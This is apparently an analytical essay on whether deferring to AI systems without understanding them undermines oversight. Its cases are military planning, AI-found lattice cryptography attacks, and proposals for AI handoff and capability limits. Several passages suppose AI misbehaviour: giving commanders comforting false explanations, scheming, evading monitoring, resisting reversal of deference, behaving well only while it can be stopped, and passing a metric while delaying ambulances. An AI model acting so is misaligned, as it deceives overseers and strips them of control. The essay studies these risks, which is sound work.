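Military commanders may have to act on plans that seem wrong to them. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare them to General William Sherman in the American Civil War. In 1863 his superior, Ulysses Grant, planned to cut the army loose from its supply lines, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. The plan broke the military rules of the time. Sherman expected it to fail but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

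Hill and Blair, who write about the US military, expect advanced AI to propose plans that seem just as reckless. They argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. If she asks the AI to explain the plan, it may only give her a comforting story, as parents do when they tell children that Santa Claus brings the presents. She would have to either act on a plan she doesn't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy that trusts its own AI.

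Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations, and questioning the system's logic slowed their decisions. Hill and Blair treat this delay as a drawback. It would be a serious one for a crew with seconds to stop a missile, but leaders planning a whole campaign usually have time to ask questions.

One proposal is to compare several independently developed AI systems instead of relying on explanations. Artillery crews fire only when separate calculations of where to aim agree within a set tolerance. Similarly, a commander would see only recommendations the systems agree on, and people would investigate disagreements. This could catch errors caused by one system's faulty data, though systems trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

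The comparison with artillery is weaker for strategy. Two crews aiming at the same target should get nearly the same answer, and an observer can see where the first shell lands and correct the aim. A general can't run a trial campaign. There may also be several good plans, and other systems probably won't propose the most original one. If Grant and Sherman had been two AI systems, their disagreement over the Vicksburg plan would still have left a human commander to judge a plan she didn't understand.

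Vicksburg is also a misleading example because people remember the baffling plans that worked more than the ones that failed. If one baffling plan in ten is brilliant and the rest are disastrous, a commander who follows them all will lose nine campaigns for each one she wins. Hill and Blair point out that Sherman knew and trusted Grant. An AI could earn some trust through its record in war games, but only as far as the games resemble the war.

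Judging by the five abilities, a commander who doesn't see why the plan is better than the obvious one could still ask how long her troops can last without supplies, how quickly the enemy could unite its forces and when it will be too late to turn back. Her staff can check many of those answers without AI. She would then know which events would show that the plan was failing, and could stop in time.

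### A chain of trust in cryptography

In November 2026, officials had to respond to an AI discovery that few of them could assess. Future quantum computers may be able to break much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

An internal research version of Claude produced four papers on lattices. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. In the two weeks before Anthropic released the papers, rumours spread, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used encryption method.

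A bank's head of technology may have to decide whether to continue moving to the new standards. She can't follow the papers, so she relies on a chain that starts with the proof assistant Lean, which checked the proofs. As Richard DeMillo points out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Lean's check doesn't establish that the formal proofs match every claim in the papers. It also doesn't show that the attack is practical.

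Lattices in the standards consist of *k* components of size *n*. The main theorem shows that, for any fixed *k*, the number of steps in the new attack grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had thought possible. But the attack can still take far too many steps to be practical. For example, if the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²), then at *n* = 256, the size used in both standards, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰. At *n* = 8,192, the new attack takes fewer steps, 2³³⁸⁰ compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but no bank uses lattices with components that large.

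These figures are invented. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated how much computation the attack would really need after Anthropic shared the results with several of its members on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack would need vastly more computation than older ones to break the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also provide higher security by increasing *k* and keeping *n* at 256, so the theorem about growing *n* doesn't directly apply to them.

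CIRG took some things on trust. It used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, and it doesn't mention rechecking the proofs in its statement. CIRG also repeats Anthropic's report that it found no better attacks on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. Lean can't confirm that report, because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. CIRG asks AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put in, which would help outsiders judge how much a failed search means.

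On 1 December, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because he considered a mistake made while rushing to change systems a greater risk than the attack. Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, compared the sizes used in the standards with the much larger ones the attack needs. He also cited the paper's statement that the attack isn't practical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and left it to NIST to decide whether to change the standards. Two days later, NIST (2026) wrote that it "has assessed the recent research results" and remained confident in its standards.

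| Link | What it checked | What remained on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Every step of the formal proofs | That the formal proofs match the papers' claims |
| CIRG | What the attack would cost against the standards | The proofs, the AI models' help with the estimate, and Anthropic's report of what it failed to find |
| Ryan | Whether the standards use sizes large enough for the attack | The paper's own account of its limits |
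| NIST | Whether the results undermine its standards | How it reached its conclusion |

The links are not fully independent, because they all start from the same papers. If the attack paper contained a mistake, everyone who relied on it would be wrong about the attack. But that would probably mean the standards are safer than people think, and the bank would still want to adopt them. The head of technology could therefore record in her register that she doesn't understand the proof of the attack and doesn't need to. A mistake in CIRG's cost estimate would matter more, although the estimate is so high that a moderate error wouldn't change her decision.

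She does need to understand that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break encryption, as Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. She also needs to compare the new standards with what the bank uses now. CIRG recommends continuing the transition because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break existing systems than to mount the new attack. Criminals can also store encrypted data today and decrypt it years later, so waiting is risky even before anyone builds such a computer.

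Even an expert's view can change when the details come out. Before the attack paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) assumed in *Now It Can Be Told* that the result was correct. He wrote that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" encryption weren't really post-quantum, although the attack seemed impractical. In an update after the release, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the computing resources the attack needs also rise exponentially as *k* grows. The threat to encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the attack. An executive who had cancelled the transition after reading the first version would have acted too soon.

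Nobody in the chain could rule out a better attack, and CIRG expects improvements soon. Anthropic said the result lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG therefore suggests using the highest security level an application can support and making encryption easy to replace. It also encourages combining two methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. These precautions make the bank less dependent on the experts being right.

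### Discoveries that outsiders cannot check

The same week, US officials announced discoveries that outsiders could not examine. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar reassurance from the two companies.

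Keeping the weaknesses secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers. But it leaves the bank's head of technology with no papers to show an expert and no proof to check in Lean. The companies also have an interest in keeping customers calm. The agencies' agreement gives her some reassurance if they examined the discoveries themselves, and less if they only repeated what the companies told them.

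The government could check part of what the companies say without knowing how an attack works. The NSA could encrypt its own messages and ask a company to read them, much as Victor tested Peggy with the coloured balls. If the company succeeded, the NSA would know the attack was real. The claim that there is no immediate threat is harder to test because it depends on how soon someone else will find the same weakness. Replacing all the bank's encryption over a weekend would be risky, but the head of technology can still speed up a transition that the bank had already planned, which is a fairly safe response to a warning she can't check.

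## Is deference without understanding a safety failure?

If the bank's head of technology speeds up the move to new encryption and the secret warning proves exaggerated, the bank has only done some work early. Deferring to an AI is not always this safe. Some people think it is dangerous even when the AI is right, because it leaves nobody able to catch the AI's mistakes. One version of the argument is:

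1. Keeping an AI system safe requires oversight, meaning that people can notice its errors and correct them.
2. People can notice and correct errors only in work they understand.
3. People who defer without understanding therefore give up oversight.
4. So deference without understanding is a safety failure.

The conclusion is about risk, not results. A driver whose brakes have failed is unsafe even if she gets home without needing them.

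### Would a well-meaning system need oversight?

One objection to the argument is that a sufficiently good system doesn't need oversight. If an AI's only goal were to help and it were far more capable than people, human corrections might only hinder it.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this idea with a story in which ants have aligned humans with ant interests, so that humans do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. He ignores how the ants managed this and asks whether they would be pleased with the result. He tells the story seven times, as the memoirs of humans aligned in different ways.

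| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and spear anteaters, and nothing else | They never study disease, and don't know what to do when the ants start dying |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to kill them |
| The old tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies still collapse |
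| Tell the ants what they have learned, without acting on it | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Only things that an ant would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hills unchanged | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants who can never leave Earth |
| Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | They send ants off at close to the speed of light, though the council was divided |

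The anteater farms come from a badly chosen reward, a familiar problem in AI safety. The other failures are harder to blame on the humans' motives. Rules that limit the humans to what ants can understand also forbid the antifungal. Without those rules, the humans have to decide for the ants whether they would like space travel. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a different creature. The ants also can't object to the spaceships, because they don't know what a spaceship is.

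People are much better placed than ants because they can ask an AI questions, learn from the answers and tell it to stop. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligent AI might understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully take part in decisions. He is sceptical, partly because physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. David Deutsch, who thinks people can understand any explanation, would presumably be more hopeful.

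The story shows why an AI's good intentions aren't enough, though it can't establish how large the gap between people and AI will become. An AI that wants to do what people want has to learn what that is, and people can tell it only about options they understand. The less they understand, the more the AI has to guess, and the less able they are to tell it when it guesses wrong.

### Can verification replace understanding?

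People can often notice an error without understanding the work that contains it. A smoke alarm alerts a householder to a fire even if she doesn't know how it works, and the proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof that no mathematician has read.

But someone has to understand what the test covers. An ordinary smoke alarm doesn't detect carbon monoxide, and a householder who doesn't know this may wrongly think she is protected from it. Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, accepts that formal proof has the same weakness, since a valid proof can answer the wrong question. He still wants AI systems to state the claims that matter most to a decision in a form that software can check, so that independent experts can examine them without relying on the system's own account.

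Suppose a city lets an AI control its traffic lights and judges it by average journey time. Over 100,000 journeys, the average falls from 20 minutes to 18, but the 200 ambulance journeys among them go from 8 minutes to 14. The ambulance delays add less than a second to the average, so the AI passes the test. Someone could catch the problem without knowing how the AI times the lights, but they would have to realise that ambulances need a separate test.

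With verification, people therefore need to understand less of the answer, provided that they understand the question. This works well when the question is simple, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. It helps less when people would need the AI's own concepts to notice what they forgot to ask.

### Can the power to reverse a decision replace it?

Correcting an error doesn't always require understanding it either. When a software update breaks a company's website, the staff can stop the damage by restoring the previous version before anyone knows what went wrong. They may still need to understand the fault to repair it.

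People can reverse a decision to defer to an AI only if they notice the problem in time and have something to go back to. That fallback can disappear while nobody is paying attention. For example, a hospital might let an AI set drug doses, knowing that its pharmacists could take over again at any time. If a tenth of the pharmacists leave each year and the hospital doesn't replace them, fewer than half will remain after seven years, and those who do will be out of practice. By then the hospital may be unable to reverse a decision it could have reversed on any day during the first year, even though nobody chose to make it permanent.

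It can also be too expensive to stop deferring to AI. If every rival uses AI to design products in a week, a company that returns to taking six months may go bankrupt. And if the AI has aims of its own, it may try to prevent people from reversing the decision to defer.

Testing an AI's work and being able to reverse it can together substitute for much of what understanding provides. The second premise would be more accurate if it said that people need either to understand an AI's work or to be able both to test it for the errors that matter and to reverse it in time.

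### Why people can rely on doctors and engineers

The argument also assumes that each person must oversee the AI alone. People who cross a bridge can't check the calculations behind it, but their society can still notice and correct errors. Other engineers check the design, inspectors look for cracks, and if a bridge collapses, investigators work out why and the profession changes how it builds the next one.

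Deference without understanding is not always a safety failure, since much of medicine depends on it. For example, nobody fully understands how metformin works. Doctors prescribe it because trials support its use and because they can stop the treatment if it does harm.

Superhuman AI lacks some of the features that make it reasonable to rely on a doctor's judgment without understanding it. A doctor's colleagues can follow her reasoning, but the only ones able to follow a superhuman AI's reasoning may be other AI systems with similar training. Patients also know roughly what doctors want because they have spent their lives among people, and they have no comparable experience with AI systems.

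Another difference is that many people may rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals decide independently whether to adopt a treatment that turns out to be harmful, and each has a 1% chance of adopting it. On average ten will adopt it, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If all 1,000 instead follow one AI model that has a 1% chance of recommending the treatment, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital adopts it and a 1% chance that all of them do.

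The harm would also be harder to discover if every hospital adopted the treatment, because doctors could compare their patients only with those of earlier years, who may have differed in other ways. If only ten of 1,000 hospitals used it, doctors could compare patients there with patients at the other 990.

### Losing the ability to judge

A society that defers to AI for long enough may lose the people who can judge the AI's work. Park, writing about mathematics in the United States, distinguishes proofs, which are products that a library can store, from understanding, which is a capacity that people acquire only through years of training under others who have it. He points out that nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos, even videos of every operation ever performed. Automated water-treatment plants still employ engineers who understand water chemistry, because automation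 eventually fails in some way that its designers didn't foresee.

People may also need this training to look inside AI systems. Park describes a small neural network that researchers trained to do modular arithmetic, the kind used with clocks, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. They found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics that nobody had shown it. They could tell what it was doing only because they already knew that mathematics. If people stop learning mathematics because AI does it better, they may lose one of their best tools for finding out what the AI is doing.

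Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, while Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He attributes such cuts largely to turmoil in federal funding. He suspects that people also question why they should pay mathematicians when machines can do the work, but he offers little evidence of how much this contributes. The stronger argument for his warning is that even if a country restores a budget in one year, it has to wait many more for new researchers to be trained.

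People have lost many skills without harm. Few can still work out a square root by hand, but this hardly matters because calculators are reliable and anyone can check the result by multiplying it by itself. The ability to judge an AI's work is more like the ability to land a plane when the autopilot fails. People rarely need it, but when they do, they can't rely on the machine instead, because it has just failed.

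Writers on *gradual disempowerment* worry about a similar loss across a whole society. Companies, ministries and courts each hand more work to AI because it does it better, until people have little influence over any of them. This can happen without any AI seizing power. A government that depends on its citizens as workers and taxpayers has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if machines did the work. Citizens could still vote, but if they couldn't follow what the ministries were doing, they wouldn't know what to vote against. Each ministry's decision to defer might be sensible on its own, so checking the decisions one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger.

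### Deferring because rivals do

Competition could force people to defer before they are ready. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that avoiding deference will become less competitive as AI improves. By "deference" he means something close to a complete handoff, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. He thinks that doing this in a rush "poses huge risks" and would much rather developers gain time for safety work. But if they can't, he thinks a rushed handoff is probably their best option.

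He would hand over only to systems slightly above the minimum level needed to automate safety research and strategy, and qualitatively no more capable than the best human experts. Such systems are less likely to scheme than more capable ones, easier to oversee on a given task, and less able to take over if they try. They could still run more than 30 times as fast as a person, doing a year's work in about 12 days, so reviewers could fall far behind even if they could follow every argument.

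Greenblatt hopes these first systems will be in what he calls a *Basin of Good Deference*, in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. He doesn't expect them to be perfect, but each generation would correct some of the faults it inherited. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

Small early differences can become large over several generations. Suppose 5% of the first generation's important decisions are seriously flawed. If each generation cuts that share by a fifth, it falls to about 0.5% after ten generations. If each generation raises it by a fifth, it reaches 31%. After one generation, the shares are 4% and 6%. People would have to check about 700 decisions to tell these apart with reasonable confidence, and they would be deferring because they found such decisions hard to check.

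Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, the AIs would perhaps have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside dangers, such as rival projects. But he mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and with anything that could make their tests misleading. The evidence for that assumption might come from AI-written safety research, and reviewers may be unable to tell whether that research is sound. If developers had only an even chance of a good start, the chance of getting one and then succeeding would be about 45%, using his figure.

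Staying on course would also take effort that developers could otherwise spend making AI more capable. Greenblatt thinks the extra work could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and the extra work takes four months, it has to let them catch up, skip some of the work or find a way to slow everyone down.

His proposal keeps some human control. People could go on making strategic choices until later systems proved good at them, and the AIs would remain *corrigible*, meaning that they would accept correction from some group of people. That group would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. Corrigibility would let people correct an AI even after they could no longer check its work. It would be most useful if the AI also told them when something was going wrong, since they might not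 notice.

### The case for handing over willingly

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs even without competitive pressure. The essay is a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group where the author had been a visiting scholar. The author thinks AIs could be wiser and kinder than people, as well as cleverer and faster, because developers can train for good character, which evolution didn't select for. The author wants AIs to think hard about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, because locking in today's moral beliefs could lock in serious mistakes.

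Before such a handoff, people would need strong evidence that the AIs:

- weren't scheming;
- were good at moral philosophy and cared about getting it right;
- would revise their values in response to new evidence;
- otherwise had stable and consistent preferences;
- were intelligent enough for the decisions in question;
- had done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

There would also be a period in which people made high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

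Bentham's Bulldog compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. The comparison leaves out that voters can remove a politician at the next election, and that her opponents and journalists are capable enough to explain what she did wrong. The essay says that a full handoff would eventually give AIs control of the legal system, which people would probably need to take power back.

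People would also struggle to confirm that the AIs were good at moral philosophy. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans. But philosophers who can't follow an AI's argument can't easily tell whether it is profound or merely persuasive.

Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject some correct moral conclusions because they dislike them, and sees this as a reason not to leave them in charge. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much harm the AI's mistakes would do. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 moral proposals, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. People with a veto reject half the good ones and nine tenths of the bad ones, so they lose 475 good proposals and avoid 45 bad ones. The veto is worth keeping if the harm from a bad proposal is more than about eleven times the benefit of a good one. That probably isn't true of proposals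 people can try out and abandon, but it could easily be true of ones that might permanently harm billions of people.

The case for handoff also depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, Conitzer thinks people might feel more comfortable entrusting themselves to a superintelligent AI, because it would be more likely than they are to find out what is right. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog would have AIs act on a compromise between the values people would hold after ideal reflection, which is very close to having the council decide what the ants would want.

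### Keeping the gap small

Another approach is to stop AI from getting too far beyond what people can follow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

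Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves out where this first limit should be set, who would check that companies complied and what would happen to a company that didn't.

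They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If it gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

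Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for newer models. Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear at that level.

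Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

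| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), describes the other two drawbacks. A developer could avoid the limit, with almost no disadvantage to itself, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

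Comparing companies would also be difficult because perplexity scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Mowshowitz (2026) points this out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he still finds the measure useful.

A limit on perplexity might therefore slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has grown 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, progress that now takes two years would take nearly four under a cap.

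Perplexity also doesn't measure how well people understand a model, so better teaching or better tools for reviewers would narrow the gap without changing the model's score. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion test comes closest to what oversight needs, because it measures whether people can still catch a misbehaving system. Developers could also test the reviewers, for example by not letting a model advise on a type of decision until reviewers could catch 90% of the errors planted in its advice.

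Limits of this kind could leave people without treatments that a more capable AI would have found. They also would not stop people from deferring carelessly. In the experiments on cognitive surrender, participants followed an AI's wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves.

### When deference is acceptable

Deference without understanding is a safety failure when nobody can notice the AI's errors and correct them by other means. Four conditions do most to determine whether people can:

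- **Reversibility:** they can undo the decision in time and still know how to manage without the AI.
- **Independent checks:** a person or test that is unlikely to share the AI's mistakes has examined the result.
- **Feedback:** errors come to light soon enough for people to act on them.
- **Evidence about aims:** there are good grounds to think that the system isn't pursuing something else.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Are there independent checks? | How soon would errors appear? | How much depends on the AI's aims? |
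|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a delivery route | Yes, the next day | A driver who knows the roads | Within hours | Very little |
| Using a theorem checked in Lean | Usually | Lean's kernel and other checkers | Perhaps never, but the proof is very unlikely to be wrong | Very little |
| Prescribing a new drug | For future patients, but not always for those it has harmed | Clinical trials | Within months or years | Somewhat, if the AI also designed the trials |
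| Letting AIs build and approve their successors | Perhaps not | Mostly other AIs | Perhaps too late | Almost entirely |

Deference can be acceptable even when some of the four conditions are missing. Accepting the theorem requires little feedback because the check is so reliable, and the delivery company needs no formal check because a bad route wastes only an afternoon. Evidence about the system's aims becomes essential when a decision is hard to reverse. Even a long track record of apparent honesty can't rule out that a system behaves well only while people can still stop it.

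These conditions can also change after people decide to defer. A second AI may stop being an independent check if its developer starts training it on the first one's output, and staff may forget how to do the work themselves. The water company could test whether its operators can still run the valves by switching the AI off for a day every few months, so that it discovers any lost skills on a planned day rather than during a flood.
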